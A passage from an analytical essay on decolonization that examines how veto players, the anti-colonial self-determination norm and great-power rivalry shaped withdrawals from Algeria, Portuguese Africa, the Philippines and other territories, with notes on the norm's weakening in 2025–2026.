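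With only five metropoles, this contrast can't separate the effect of political theory from that of the other differences between Britain and Spain. The long delay between accepting popular sovereignty and giving up colonies is a more serious problem. France introduced votes for all men in 1848 and conquered most of its African and Asian empire after 1870, as a republic. French voters accepted the contradiction for generations because few of them thought of Africans as a people with political rights, and few Africans were in a position to change their minds. Popular sovereignty gave colonial politicians an argument that their rulers found hard to answer, but it did not determine when those rulers would leave.

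### Who can refuse

A veto player is a person, party or institution whose consent is needed to change policy. In *Ending Empire*, Spruyt (2005) argues that fragmented governments give hard-liners more chances to veto concessions to nationalists, which makes violent conflict more likely.

If each veto player independently has a 70 percent chance of accepting a withdrawal, a government with one veto player has a 70 percent chance of approving it. With three, the chance falls to 34 percent (0.7³), and with five, to 17 percent. In practice the fall is usually less steep, because politicians copy and bargain with one another. But a prime minister who wants to leave a colony is still in a weaker position if several parties can each bring down the government.

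Britain had few veto players. One party usually had a majority in the House of Commons, and the cabinet controlled that party's business. The Conservatives still had a settler lobby, which Goldsworthy considers one of the main restraints on ministers before 1959. He finds few cases where it forced a decision. Ministers knew how strong it was and mostly avoided proposals that would provoke it, so counting parliamentary defeats would miss most of its influence. Ministers could give way on Cyprus in 1958 and 1959, after years of insisting that Britain needed it as a base, because by then most of their backbenchers were ready to agree.

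After the 1959 election a new generation of Conservatives became prominent, and Goldsworthy thinks this shifted the party's majority enough to allow a new policy in East and Central Africa. The right still resisted. In 1961 more than 90 Conservative members of parliament signed a motion criticising the government's plans for Northern Rhodesia, today's Zambia, and Lord Salisbury attacked Macleod in the House of Lords as "too clever by half". But bringing Macmillan down would probably have put Labour in power, and Labour wanted to decolonise at least as fast.

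The French Fourth Republic (1946–1958) had more than twenty governments, all of them coalitions. A deputy who opposed concessions in Algeria could help overthrow the prime minister and expect the next one to come from much the same group of parties, perhaps with a firmer policy. Kahler observes that Britain's Conservative and Labour parties both handled the colonial question with little friction, whereas in France it helped destroy the regime. Spruyt also applies his argument to the Netherlands, which fought two campaigns in Indonesia before it withdrew.

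The Fourth Republic sometimes gave up control of dependents despite its fragmented party system. In June 1954 Pierre Mendès France became prime minister and promised to resign if he could not end the war in Indochina within about a month, and he reached a settlement in time. France gave up Morocco and Tunisia less than two years later under the same constitution. The number of parties hadn't changed, but fewer deputies cared enough about these territories to bring down a government over them. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how many of them would lose something from withdrawal.

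The form of control also affected whether politics at home blocked release. According to the encyclopedia article *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, Britain preferred local autonomy, while France aimed to absorb its colonies into a single republic and so resisted independence more firmly. Britain could add elected members to a colony's council by an order from London that few voters noticed. France treated Algeria as part of its own territory, so any French government that offered independence was proposing to give up part of the country.

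### Algeria

Guy Mollet, a socialist, became French prime minister in early 1956 after campaigning on a promise of peace in Algeria and calling the war there stupid. On 6 February he went to Algiers to prepare the way for a new resident minister, General Georges Catroux, whom the settlers thought too liberal. A crowd pelted Mollet with tomatoes. Catroux stepped down the same day, and Mollet replaced him with a man who pursued the war harder. Lee and Paine find that colonies of democracies tended to get wider voting rights earlier when the left was in power, because left-wing parties had fewer ties to the colonial project. Mollet's retreat shows that having the left in power could make little difference when settlers organised against reform.

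Two years later the settlers and the army went further. In April 1958 parliament voted out a government that had accepted British and American mediation in a dispute with Tunisia. The next candidate for prime minister, Pierre Pflimlin, had spoken publicly of negotiating with the rebels. On 13 May, the day parliament was to vote on him, a crowd stormed the government building in Algiers, and army officers joined a committee that demanded a government it approved of. Paratroopers took control of Corsica and prepared to land near Paris. Pflimlin resigned. On 1 June parliament made Charles de Gaulle prime minister, and it soon gave him authority to write a new constitution.

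Many of the officers expected de Gaulle to keep Algeria French. He gave the presidency much more power, including the right to call referendums and to govern by decree in an emergency, and made it harder for parliament to overthrow governments. In September 1959 he offered Algerians self-determination. In January 1961 he put the policy to a referendum, and about three-quarters of those who voted approved.

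The referendum moved the decision from parliament, where the settlers' allies could threaten one coalition after another, to the national electorate. A million settlers were a small minority among voters who were paying for the war and sending their sons to fight in it.

The army could still refuse to give up Algeria. In April 1961 four retired generals seized Algiers, but this time many conscripts refused to cooperate after hearing de Gaulle on their transistor radios ordering soldiers not to obey the rebels. Their refusal helped end the revolt in four days. France signed an agreement with the Algerian nationalists in March 1962, and about nine in ten voters in metropolitan France approved it the next month.

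De Gaulle did not much object to empire in principle, but he rejected full integration of Algeria partly because Algerians would then be free to move to France. He told a confidant in 1959 that his village, Colombey-les-Deux-Églises ("of the two churches"), would become Colombey of the two mosques. He faced the conflict Strang describes between citizenship and empire, and resolved it by reserving citizenship for the French.

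Algeria is the best single case for Spruyt's theory, since France negotiated its independence after removing most of the vetoes in parliament. But France got a new constitution and an unusually determined and prestigious leader at the same time, and no one can say how much each contributed. De Gaulle also used his power to intensify the military campaign in 1959, and the war lasted almost four years after he took office. A president with the same powers who wanted to keep Algeria could probably have fought for longer than any coalition.

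### Portugal

Portugal had almost no veto players. António Salazar had ruled it as a dictator since 1932, with censors, a political police and no free elections. Its constitution had called the colonies "overseas provinces" since 1951, and in the 1960s the government told the world it had no colonies. In April 1961, weeks after a revolt began in Angola, the defence minister and other senior officers tried to remove Salazar, partly because they wanted to change policy in Africa. Salazar dismissed them, took over the defence ministry and sent troops to Angola.

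Portugal had no free elections, so the families who bore the burden of the war could not vote against the government. Many young men avoided conscription by leaving for France, which removed some of the people most likely to oppose the war. Lee and Paine count the ruling groups of authoritarian metropoles, along with settlers, as opponents of power for non-whites. Salazar's regime had justified itself for decades as the guardian of a Portuguese nation spanning several continents, so letting the colonies go would have put the regime's survival at risk.

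Marcelo Caetano, who succeeded him in 1968, kept the same policy. By the early 1970s the war in Portuguese Guinea was going badly. The governor, General António de Spínola, wanted to negotiate, but Caetano forbade it. According to Spínola, Caetano said he would rather suffer an honourable military defeat in Guinea than make a deal with terrorists, because a deal would set a precedent for Angola and Mozambique.

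Many officers in Guinea feared that the government would blame them for the next defeat, as it had blamed the commanders in Goa. When India invaded Goa in December 1961, Salazar ordered the heavily outnumbered garrison to fight to the last man. It surrendered, and he punished its commanders.

The movement that overthrew the regime began with a dispute about promotion. Portugal was short of career officers. In July 1973 the government let wartime conscript officers join the permanent corps after a short course and count their earlier service towards seniority. Career captains who had done several tours in Africa saw these men overtaking them. They began to meet in secret, and their complaints soon widened to the war and then to the dictatorship. On 25 April 1974 they took Lisbon in less than a day, with very little bloodshed.

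Spínola became president and hoped to replace the empire gradually with a federation. The younger officers wanted Portugal to leave its colonies, and soldiers in Africa had largely stopped fighting. In July a new law recognised the colonies' right to independence. White settlers in Mozambique seized the main radio station in September, but their revolt collapsed within days because the Portuguese army did not join it, unlike the French army, which had joined the settlers in Algiers in 1958. All five African colonies were independent by November 1975, and about half a million people left for Portugal.

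Strang counts Portugal's empire among those that outside pressure dissolved, which is partly right because guerrilla movements had exhausted the army. But that pressure had lasted over a decade without changing the policy. Portugal left when army officers, who were suffering the war's losses and had the weapons to remove the government, decided to stop fighting.

### The Philippines

In the Algerian and Portuguese cases, organised interests mostly wanted to keep control, but American politics favoured releasing the Philippines. The United States had taken the islands from Spain in 1898 and then conquered them in a war against Filipino nationalists. Filipinos could sell most goods in the United States tariff-free, and as American nationals they were exempt from the laws that kept out other Asian immigrants. American rule therefore exposed American producers and workers to Filipino competition.

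Few people objected to Philippine imports or immigration until the late 1920s, when farm prices were low and Filipino immigration to California was increasing. Then beet farmers and American companies that had invested in Cuban sugar complained about Philippine sugar, and dairy farmers complained about coconut oil, which manufacturers used in margarine. Trade unions and anti-Asian groups wanted to exclude Filipino workers, and in January 1930 a white mob in Watsonville, California, attacked Filipino farm labourers for several days and killed one of them. The Depression made all these groups more insistent.

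Congress passed an independence act over President Herbert Hoover's veto in January 1933, but the Philippine legislature rejected it. A similar act, the Tydings–McDuffie Act, became law in March 1934. It provided for ten years of self-government under American supervision, followed by independence. Its details followed the lobbies' wishes very closely. During the transition, it limited duty-free imports of Philippine sugar to 850,000 tons a year and also capped those of coconut oil and rope. It cut Filipino immigration to 50 people a year almost immediately, but let Hawaii's sugar planters bring in labourers if they needed them.

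Selfish interests do not fully explain the independence act. Congress could have restricted both sugar and immigration without giving up the islands, and for ten years it did. Two months after the act, it passed a law setting quotas on sugar from all sources, including the Philippines. Puerto Rico also sent large amounts of duty-free sugar to the mainland, but Congress passed no independence act for it. American companies owned much of Puerto Rico's sugar industry and would have lost from separation, whereas Filipinos and Spaniards owned most of the mills in the Philippines.

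The Philippines also had a long-standing political claim. The United States had allowed an elected assembly there in 1907 and promised in 1916 to grant independence once the islands had a stable government. Filipino politicians sent repeated missions to Washington to ask when. Strang's theory predicts this sequence, in which a democratic metropole creates a legislature that then demands independence. The promise made release respectable, and the lobbies gave enough members of Congress a reason to vote for it. The promise alone had failed to bring independence for more than fifteen years, and the lobbies alone might have failed too.

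### Do democracies fight less for their colonies?

Britain and France had elected parliaments while they held the two largest overseas empires of the twentieth century, so democracy does not prevent a country from ruling others. Gartzke and Rohner found no robust link between democracy and having fewer colonies.

Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting go without a fight*, found that between 1900 and 1994 democratic metropoles were significantly less likely than non-democratic ones to go to war with colonies that were achieving independence. The colony's form of government made no significant difference. The effect seems to come mainly from institutional limits on the executive, and much less from mass politics or competition between parties. War was more likely when the colony and the metropole were closer in power, and less likely when the metropole was in decline, which fits the evidence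 that declining powers tend to avoid conflict.

Democracies fought wars in Algeria, Indochina and Indonesia, but they fought less relative to the number of colonies they held. Nearly all the colonies that left peacefully after 1945 were theirs. Portugal, then a dictatorship, held only a few colonies and fought long wars in three of them.

Any comparison of democracies and dictatorships during the main decades of decolonization depends heavily on Portugal, because after 1945 Portugal and Spain were the only dictatorships in Western Europe with overseas colonies. Portugal was also unusually poor and had large settler populations in Angola and Mozambique. A finding about war also can't show whether democracies let go sooner, because a metropole can avoid war either by releasing a colony early or by ruling one that has no strong independence movement.

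Goldsmith and He find that constraints on the executive make war less likely, while Spruyt argues that a fragmented government makes it more likely. These findings appear to conflict, but they rest partly on different comparisons. Goldsmith and He compare democracies with dictatorships, while much of Spruyt's evidence comes from differences among democracies. Britain's cabinet had to answer to parliament, which made a long and brutal war politically risky, but no small party could stop it from making concessions. France's coalitions also had to answer to parliament, but a small group could block concessions. A state might therefore be most likely to leave peacefully when its government can lose office over a war but doesn't need the settlers' consent to end one. That would reconcile the two findings, though neither study tested it directly.

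Domestic vetoes also protect whatever policy is already in place, so the result of a deadlock depends on that policy. Algeria was legally French, so a deadlock in Paris meant that the war continued. Portugal's generals and ministers could not agree on an alternative in 1961, so their troops stayed in Africa. In the Philippines, the Tydings–McDuffie Act made independence the default. Once it was law and Filipinos had accepted it, independence would arrive on a fixed date unless Congress passed a new law to stop it. By then the sugar growers and trade unions who had wanted the Philippines out could block any attempt to keep them. The islands became independent on schedule on 4 July 1946, despite a world war and a Japanese invasion.

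Democracy is thus a rather poor guide to whether a country will release a dependent. Release depends more on who bears the burden of control, who benefits from it, and which of them can block a change. Voting favors release when it gives power to the people who bear the burden, as de Gaulle's referendums did. It can also help settlers block release by giving them seats in parliament and a chance to bring down any government that tries to leave.

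## Did anti-colonial norms cause withdrawal or only justify it?

After 1945 the French, Portuguese and American governments, despite their very different politics, all had to explain why they ruled other peoples, which few governments had needed to do in 1900. They had to because of the self-determination norm, the shared expectation that peoples should govern themselves and that ruling them from outside needs an excuse. The norm became stronger in the same decades in which the empires broke up, but that timing does not show that it caused the withdrawals. Speeches about freedom are also weak evidence, because a government that leaves a colony to save money will often prefer to say that it left on principle.

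### How a norm could move a strong state

A norm might persuade the people in charge. Crawford (2002), in *Argument and Change in World Politics*, treats political decisions as practical arguments with a goal, a belief about cause and effect, and a conclusion about what to do. The usual British argument for staying in Africa was roughly that Africans should eventually govern themselves, but they could learn to do so only under European supervision, so Britain had to stay for now. An opponent could attack any step, for example by denying that supervision teaches self-government, or by pointing to India, which was already holding elections. This argument was easier to attack than a plain claim of conquest because it conceded that colonial rule should end.

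Leaders who are not persuaded that colonial rule is wrong may still worry about being shamed for it. They want votes, trade and military cooperation from other governments, and Crawford points out that coercing others for long periods is very expensive. If those governments regard colonial rule as an outrage, it becomes harder to get any of this from them.

A norm can also give the metropole's opponents a common demand. A farmer angry about cocoa prices, a clerk passed over for promotion and a docker who wants equal pay have separate complaints, which a colonial government can settle one at a time. If all three demand self-government, the government can no longer satisfy them separately, and the cost of control rises. A historian who looks only at the budget will conclude that the colony became too expensive, and will miss the norm's part in raising the cost.

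Finally, a norm can change which outcomes officials consider possible. *100 years of empire and decolonization* (Sabaratnam 2022) surveys a century of articles in *International Affairs*, a journal close to the British establishment. In the 1920s, some contributors thought Africans would need European supervision more or less permanently. By the middle of the century, people in Britain were mostly asking when Africans could rule themselves, rather than whether they could. A government that expects to leave a colony eventually has much less reason to fight for it than one that hopes to keep it permanently, because fighting would only delay its departure.

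### From sacred trust to immediate independence

The League of Nations created the first institution based on this idea, the mandate system for former German and Ottoman territories. The League's founding treaty called the welfare of their inhabitants a "sacred trust of civilisation". The governing powers reported every year to a commission in Geneva, which could question them but could not give them orders. The word "trust" implied that the territories would eventually govern themselves, but the League set no date for most of them.

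The UN Charter of 1945 went a little further by naming the self-determination of peoples among the organisation's purposes, but it gave no colony a right to independence. The governing powers again accepted a "sacred trust" for colonies in general, and promised to develop self-government. They also agreed to send the UN statistics on economic, social and educational conditions, but did not have to report on politics. The rules were stricter for trust territories, most of which were former mandates. The UN could hear petitions from these territories and send visiting missions, and the stated aim included independence. In 1954 one of these missions suggested that Tanganyika, the mainland of today's Tanzania, could become independent within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any timetable, but Tanganyika became independent seven years later.

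The decisive text was Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the granting of independence to colonial countries and peoples* (1960). Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed the subject, but according to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1514*, 43 African and Asian countries sponsored the version that passed. The resolution described foreign rule as a denial of human rights and called for immediate steps to transfer power. Britain's argument for staying depended on colonies being unprepared for independence, which the resolution ruled out as a pretext for delay.

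On 14 December 1960, 89 countries voted for the UN declaration on colonial independence and none voted against. Nine abstained: Australia, Belgium, Britain, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States. All except the Dominican Republic governed dependents. The Netherlands voted in favour, although it still ruled western New Guinea. The Soviet Union and Hungary also voted in favour, four years after the Soviet invasion of Hungary. A companion resolution the next day made this easier for Moscow, because it was aimed at territories geographically separate from the country that ran them, which in practice meant overseas colonies.

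The declaration was not legally binding, and the abstainers kept their territories for the time being. But not even Portugal would vote openly for colonial rule any longer. Britain also cared enough about appearances that Macmillan asked President Eisenhower to have the United States abstain, although American diplomats had wanted to vote in favour.

In 1961 the Assembly set up a committee to supervise how the declaration was carried out, and the next year it enlarged the committee to 24 members. In *Worldmaking after Empire*, Getachew stresses the committee's broad powers to investigate colonial rule and hear petitions from colonial subjects. Earlier, only people in trust territories could count on having their petitions heard. The committee still needed the governing power's permission to visit a territory, and Britain and the United States walked out of it in 1971.

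### Who wrote the norm

In 1960 two political theorists, John Plamenatz and Rupert Emerson, explained these events as the spread of Western ideals. They argued that Europe had taught its subjects about freedom and democracy, and that the subjects then used these ideas against European rule. Getachew instead credits the right that the Assembly proclaimed largely to anti-colonial politicians and writers, who changed the principle as they adopted it.

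Many of them met in the 1930s and 1940s through black American universities and political groups in London. They included Kwame Nkrumah, Nnamdi Azikiwe (later Nigeria's first president) and the Trinidadian journalist George Padmore. In 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, an independent member of the League of Nations, and the League failed to protect it. This suggested that membership of an international organisation was not enough to protect a state. Getachew calls the problem "unequal integration", meaning that colonies and weak states already belonged to international society but had heavier duties and fewer rights than European states. Nkrumah and his allies wanted independence to be the first step towards African federation and a fairer world economy. They won independence but achieved very little of the rest, so the norm that survives is narrower than the one they intended.

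The UN began working on a right to self-determination well before 1960. *Protean Power and Revolutions in Rights* (Reus-Smit 2017) traces this work through the committees that drafted the human rights treaties. After 1918, self-determination had been a right for ethnically defined nations in Europe. That version was useless to most colonies, which contained many ethnic groups, and the Nazis had discredited ethnic claims. In 1950 Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia asked for a study of self-determination as part of human rights. Two years later the General Assembly declared self-determination a prerequisite for all other fundamental rights.

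This was a clever place to make the claim, because Western governments had been presenting human rights as universal. It was much harder for a British diplomat to argue that Kenyans weren't human than that they weren't ready for self-government. Reus-Smit shows that these governments then tried to limit how far the new treaties would apply in colonies, and that India and other newly independent states defeated the attempt.

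### The case for norms as a cause

Philpott's *Revolutions in Sovereignty* (2001) argues that two revolutions in ideas produced the modern system of states. The Protestant Reformation led to sovereign states in Europe, and ideas of nationalism and racial equality extended sovereign statehood to the colonies. In each case, Philpott argues, the ideas won converts who organised and then protested or rebelled, and their conflict with the old order led to new rules. He accepts that empires became more expensive and more deadly to maintain, but disputes that this alone ended British and French rule. Crawford goes further and attributes decolonization to ethical arguments rather than to power politics or economics.

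Robert Jackson's chapter *The Weight of Ideas in Decolonization* (1993) emphasises a change in what qualified a territory for statehood. Before the war, colonial governments expected a people to show that it could run a modern state, but by 1960 being a colony was enough. This fits Strang's finding that old colonies were no more likely to leave than young ones, since such a change would let territories at very different stages of development become independent at about the same time. It would also explain why Norman Brook's 1957 forecasts were so far out, because he was still judging colonies by whether they were ready for independence.

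I find the change in how governments disposed of unwanted colonies more persuasive. Some colonies had always been unprofitable, and governments used to sell them. France sold Louisiana to the United States in 1803, Russia sold Alaska in 1867, and Denmark sold its Caribbean islands in 1917. After 1945 there were still plenty of burdensome colonies and at least one rich buyer (the United States offered Denmark $100 million for Greenland in 1946, and Denmark refused). Yet governments almost never sold their colonies, and gave them to the inhabitants instead. Falling returns can explain why a government wanted to be rid of a territory, but to explain why it handed the territory to local politicians for nothing, we also need some belief about who was entitled to it.

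Reus-Smit also points out gaps in power-based explanations. Most metropoles came out of the war determined to keep their empires. The United States grew less hostile to those empires as the Cold War set in, and some colonies with weak independence movements left at about the same time as colonies with strong ones. Reus-Smit adds that the number of new states rose from 1.26 a year between 1946 and 1960 to 3.86 a year in the decade after the declaration.

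That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A rate of 1.26 a year over fifteen years makes only about 19 states, and nearly that many joined the UN in 1960 alone, so the earlier rate almost certainly leaves out 1960. But the territories that left in 1960 were all independent before the vote in mid-December, and counting them gives about 2.5 new states a year before the declaration. UN membership rose from 99 at the time of the vote to 127 ten years later, or 2.8 a year, so the rate did not increase much. Decolonization was also partly a cause of the declaration, since the new African members helped to pass it.

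The best direct evidence that officials felt pressure from anti-colonial norms is a British document from 1954. In it, W. G. Wilson of the Colonial Office's international relations department argued that other governments' hostility to colonialism had become "a concrete and important factor" limiting what Britain could achieve abroad. Goldsworthy reports that Wilson also thought colonial policy had to take this hostility into account, especially because it encouraged nationalist politicians in the colonies. This was internal advice, so Wilson was not writing to impress the public. He describes the norm shaming Britain's government and strengthening its opponents, but not persuading anyone that colonialism was wrong.

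But Wilson's job was to worry about foreign opinion, and Britain's conduct over the next few years gives little sign that ministers worried as much. Britain kept fighting in Kenya, declared a state of emergency in Cyprus after Greek Cypriots began an armed revolt in 1955, and attacked Egypt in 1956. The norm had become one of the drawbacks of keeping an empire, but in the mid-1950s the government was still willing to accept it.

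### Old ideas, selfish users

Gartzke and Rohner accept that moral arguments may have helped to end the empires, but they warn against praising the West for acting on conscience, because Western states had ignored ethical objections for hundreds of years. Under the Spanish *encomienda* system, for example, colonists received the labour of indigenous people and were supposed to protect them and teach them Christianity in return. In practice the colonists did as they liked. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas denounced the system to the Spanish court, and in 1542 the king issued laws to restrain it, but Spain kept its mainland empire for almost three centuries after that. Since the moral case against empire was already so old, it can't by itself explain the withdrawals of 1960.

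One reply is that the older critics mostly asked for subjects to be treated better, while the claim that every people is entitled to govern itself at once, ready or not, dates from after 1945. Another is that the people making this claim could make it at the UN, where India and Ghana had the same vote as Britain. In the 1820s, Reus-Smit notes, the European powers discussed the fate of Spain's American colonies at meetings the rebels could not attend.

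These replies are much more convincing for some territories than for others. India could vote at the UN as an independent state only because Britain had already left, and Britain left under severe overstretch. The early departures, which had other causes, created the UN majority that put pressure on the remaining empires. Norms therefore explain little about the withdrawals from India or Indonesia, but they could explain a good deal about those from small colonies in the 1960s and 1970s.

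Tesser raises a different objection in *Rethinking the End of Empire*, doubting that there was much nationalism to begin with. Many activists wanted equal pay, imperial citizenship or more local autonomy. Local elites often claimed to speak for the people while trying to protect their own position. The great powers encouraged nationalism in one another's territories when it suited them, above all during the First World War. Tesser argues that governments in distant capitals misread all sorts of unrest as a demand for nation-states and responded by recognising new states.

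This damages Philpott's account, in which ideas first win over large numbers of people. But the norm could still have had a good deal of influence over the metropole. If officials in London saw every strike as nationalism and believed that nationalism always won in the end, that belief could make them leave whether or not it was true. The norm also matters when people invoke it for selfish reasons. The metropole still has to answer a politician who demands self-determination because he wants to be president, and an answer is harder to find when 89 governments have endorsed the principle.

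Portugal is a harder case for those who think norms caused withdrawal. It relabelled its colonies "overseas provinces" before joining the UN in 1955, then reported that it had no non-self-governing territories. The General Assembly rejected this in December 1960 and listed the Portuguese colonies by name. The next year Portugal repealed the law that had denied citizenship to most Africans in its colonies on the African mainland. So the norm affected Portugal's constitution, its vocabulary and some of its laws, but not who governed Angola, where Portugal fought on until the coup of 1974.

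### Telling a cause from a pretext

How metropoles acted is better evidence of whether anti-colonial norms caused withdrawal than what their leaders may have believed, especially where other pressures to leave were weak. *The false promise of the better argument* points out that nobody can observe genuine persuasion. Scholars are apt to find it wherever they like the argument. If the norm was only a pretext, a metropole should have kept any territory that was cheap to run, quiet and profitable. If it was a cause, the metropole should have given up some of these territories, and should have left sooner where the UN had more say.

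The Australian territory of Papua New Guinea comes closest to a clean test. There was no war of independence. A large, mostly foreign-owned copper mine had just opened on Bougainville, and many politicians from the highlands wanted independence postponed. Australia was one of five countries to vote against the UN General Assembly's *Implementation of the Declaration on the Granting of Independence* (1970). In December 1972 a Labor government took office under Gough Whitlam, who thought it wrong, and embarrassing, for Australia to have a colony. Australia voted for the 1973 version, and Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975. Australia kept paying it large grants, so leaving saved little money. The norm does seem to have influenced Australian policy, but only after an election brought in people who believed in it.

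Brunei, a small oil state on Borneo, was even cheaper for Britain. Its sultan paid for the Gurkha battalion that protected him and was in no hurry to lose British protection. Britain still pressed him into full independence, which came in 1984. The UN General Assembly had criticised the arrangement, and British ministers disliked answering abroad for an absolute monarchy they did not control. But Britain kept the parts of the relationship that paid. Shell stayed in Brunei, and so did the Gurkhas, at the sultan's expense.

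In January 1968, the ruler of Abu Dhabi offered to help pay for British forces to stay in the Persian Gulf. The defence secretary, Denis Healey, publicly scorned the idea of British soldiers as hired men for Arab sheikhs. The case is ambiguous. Healey's response suggests that a norm influenced the decision to withdraw, but the Labour cabinet was also cutting social spending and needed a visible military cut to match.

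It is also hard to tell whether norms caused France to leave French West Africa, which cost it almost nothing. France had agreed to independence in 1960 for its two UN-supervised trust territories, Togo and Cameroon, and then struggled to explain to neighbouring colonies why they should wait. But it also feared the cost of giving Africans equal citizenship.

Comparing UN trust territories with less supervised dependencies gives a rough measure of what UN supervision achieved. The effect is clearest in Somalia. The UN returned the former Italian colony to Italy in 1950 for ten years only, and it became independent on 1 July 1960. Britain had made no such promise about its own Somali territory next door, but released it five days earlier so that the two could unite. Tanganyika, also a trust territory, became independent a year before Uganda and two years before Kenya, though it also had far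 fewer settlers than Kenya. But the trust territories of Rwanda and Burundi left Belgian rule two years after the Congo, an ordinary colony. Without a fixed date, supervision seems to have sped up independence by a year or two at most.

The norm usually failed when a government was determined to stay. No territory had a stronger legal claim to be free of its ruler than South West Africa, today's Namibia, which South Africa had received as a League of Nations mandate. South Africa refused to make it a trust territory, ignored the UN General Assembly's 1966 decision to end the mandate, and left only in 1990, after a long war.

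Hong Kong shows what could happen where the norm did not apply. The territory was prosperous and fairly quiet. In 1972 China had it removed from the UN's list of colonies because China wanted it back and did not want it to become independent. Britain stayed for another 25 years, then handed Hong Kong to China without a referendum there.

These cases suggest that the anti-colonial norm tipped decisions toward withdrawal when the metropole had little at stake, but rarely when it had a lot. The norm influenced the form of withdrawal more widely, because it made independence almost the only respectable way to give up a colony.

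### The norm in 2025 and 2026

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a norm into three stages. Campaigners first promote it, then governments quickly adopt it, and finally people take it for granted and leaders hardly consider breaking it. By this standard, the norm against conquest was once in the last stage but no longer is.

Russia announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions in September 2022, after staging referendums under military occupation. The next month 143 countries condemned the annexation in the UN General Assembly, 5 voted against and 35 abstained. In February 2025 a resolution reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity received only 93 votes, with 18 against, including the United States, and 65 abstentions. The texts differed, and Washington was trying to start peace talks, so opinion changed less than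 the fall in votes implies. But in November 2025 an American peace plan proposed treating Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as Russian in practice. Disapproval alone did not prevent the conquest, though Ukraine's allies have raised Russia's losses by supplying weapons and imposing sanctions.

Donald Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland tests whether the norm restrains a state far more powerful than its target. Greenland governs most of its own affairs within the Kingdom of Denmark, and a 2009 Danish law recognises its right to become independent. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking it by force. A poll that month found 85 percent of Greenlanders against joining the United States and 6 percent in favour. In March he told Congress that he supported Greenlanders' right to determine their own future, and moments later that America would get the island "one way or the other". In January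 2026 he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that opposed the acquisition. Within days he dropped the threat and said he would not use force. European governments had objected on grounds of self-determination, but they had also prepared to retaliate, and financial markets had fallen, so we can't tell how much the principle contributed.

That same month American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Trump said the United States would run the country for a time. No American government had talked so openly about ruling another country since the occupation of Iraq.

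Some evidence points the other way. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, to Mauritius, though nobody could have forced it to. The International Court of Justice had advised in 2019 that Britain should end its rule there, and the General Assembly had agreed by a large majority. As in Brunei, Britain planned to keep what it valued most, here an air and naval base used mainly by the United States, which it would lease for 99 years.

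Scholars had noticed weaknesses in the norm before these events. The political scientist Dan Altman showed in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare since 1945, but states still seized small pieces of land fairly often. Tanisha Fazal, who studies how states disappear, warned in 2025 that a settlement rewarding Russia could make conquest normal again. But neither Moscow nor Washington has defended foreign rule as such. Russia held its referendums, and Trump invited the Greenlanders to choose. Both governments still wanted an excuse, but they cared less than their predecessors whether anyone believed it.

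## How did rivalry between great powers help dependents?

Disapproval rarely moved a metropole that had a lot at stake, but a rival great power could also offer weapons and money. Between 1945 and 1991, the most important rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union. Both professed to oppose colonialism, and their competition helped some dependents become independent but helped keep others under foreign control.

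### Weapons, better offers and pressure from friends

A rival can help dependents most directly by arming or funding their resistance. France did this for Britain's American colonies, and its fleet helped trap a British army at Yorktown in 1781. Communist China supplied artillery to the Viet Minh, the Vietnamese independence movement that defeated France at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Portugal's isolated garrisons in Guinea relied on air support until 1973, when rebels began shooting down the aircraft with Soviet missiles.

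Help from a rival power makes a dependent harder to control, but how much harder is unclear. American Stinger missiles reached the Afghan rebels in September 1986, and Soviet troops had left by February 1989. But the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 1999 that Gorbachev had been looking for a way out before the missiles arrived.

A rival can also offer a client state a better bargain. In July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help Egypt build a dam at Aswan, and the Soviet Union later financed much of it. In 1972 Egypt expelled roughly 15,000 Soviet military advisers, and Moscow let them go without a fight. By the end of the decade Egypt was one of the largest recipients of American aid.

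A patron competing with such an offer has to meet a minimum:

least the patron must offer = value of the rival's offer − cost of switching

A rival's offer can make a patron either more generous or more repressive. Suppose a rival offers a client $150 million a year, and changing sides would cost the client the equivalent of $80 million in useless spare parts, retraining and the risk of a coup. The patron can keep the client for $70 million. If the cost of switching falls to $30 million, the patron must either pay $120 million or raise that cost again by stationing troops in the country or threatening to invade.

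A metropole's own ally may also put pressure on it if the ally fears that a long colonial war will help their common rival. The United States had taken this position on Indonesia by the end of 1948.

### Who decides what counts as a state

Great powers also influence which independence movements end up with a state. In *Friends in High Places*, Coggins (2011) argues that events inside a territory don't fully explain which movements succeed, because a new state also needs existing states to accept it. In a later book, *Power Politics and State Formation in the Twentieth Century*, she concludes that the strongest states decisively influence the outcome and usually act on their own narrow political interests. According to a review from the USC US-China Institute, leaders in her model try to coordinate their decisions, and a new state is secure once enough of the important ones have recognised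 it.

Biafra, which broke away from Nigeria in 1967, never came near this threshold. Britain and the Soviet Union both armed Nigeria, only five countries recognised Biafra, and it collapsed in January 1970. Somaliland has governed itself since 1991, but no UN member recognised it for more than thirty years.

Great powers' influence is harder to measure when a movement is winning, because they often wait to see who wins before they recognise anyone. Bangladesh became independent mainly because the Indian army defeated Pakistan in December 1971. In 1972 China, Pakistan's ally, vetoed Bangladesh's application to join the UN, but this only delayed its membership until 1974.

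Most colonies did not face this problem, because the metropole recognised the new state itself and other countries followed. A metropole that wanted to stay risked other countries recognising the rebels first, after which it could no longer present the war as an internal matter.

### Indonesia, 1945–1949

Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta proclaimed the Republic of Indonesia on 17 August 1945, two days after Japan, which had occupied the Dutch colony, announced its surrender. The Dutch wanted the colony back. A 1945 estimate put its direct and indirect prewar contribution at almost 14 percent of Dutch national income. In April 1947 the prime minister, Louis Beel, warned that the Netherlands would go bankrupt if it left Indonesia. Both the estimate and the warning come from the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of Pierre van der Eng's *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of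 Indonesia, 1947–49* (1988).

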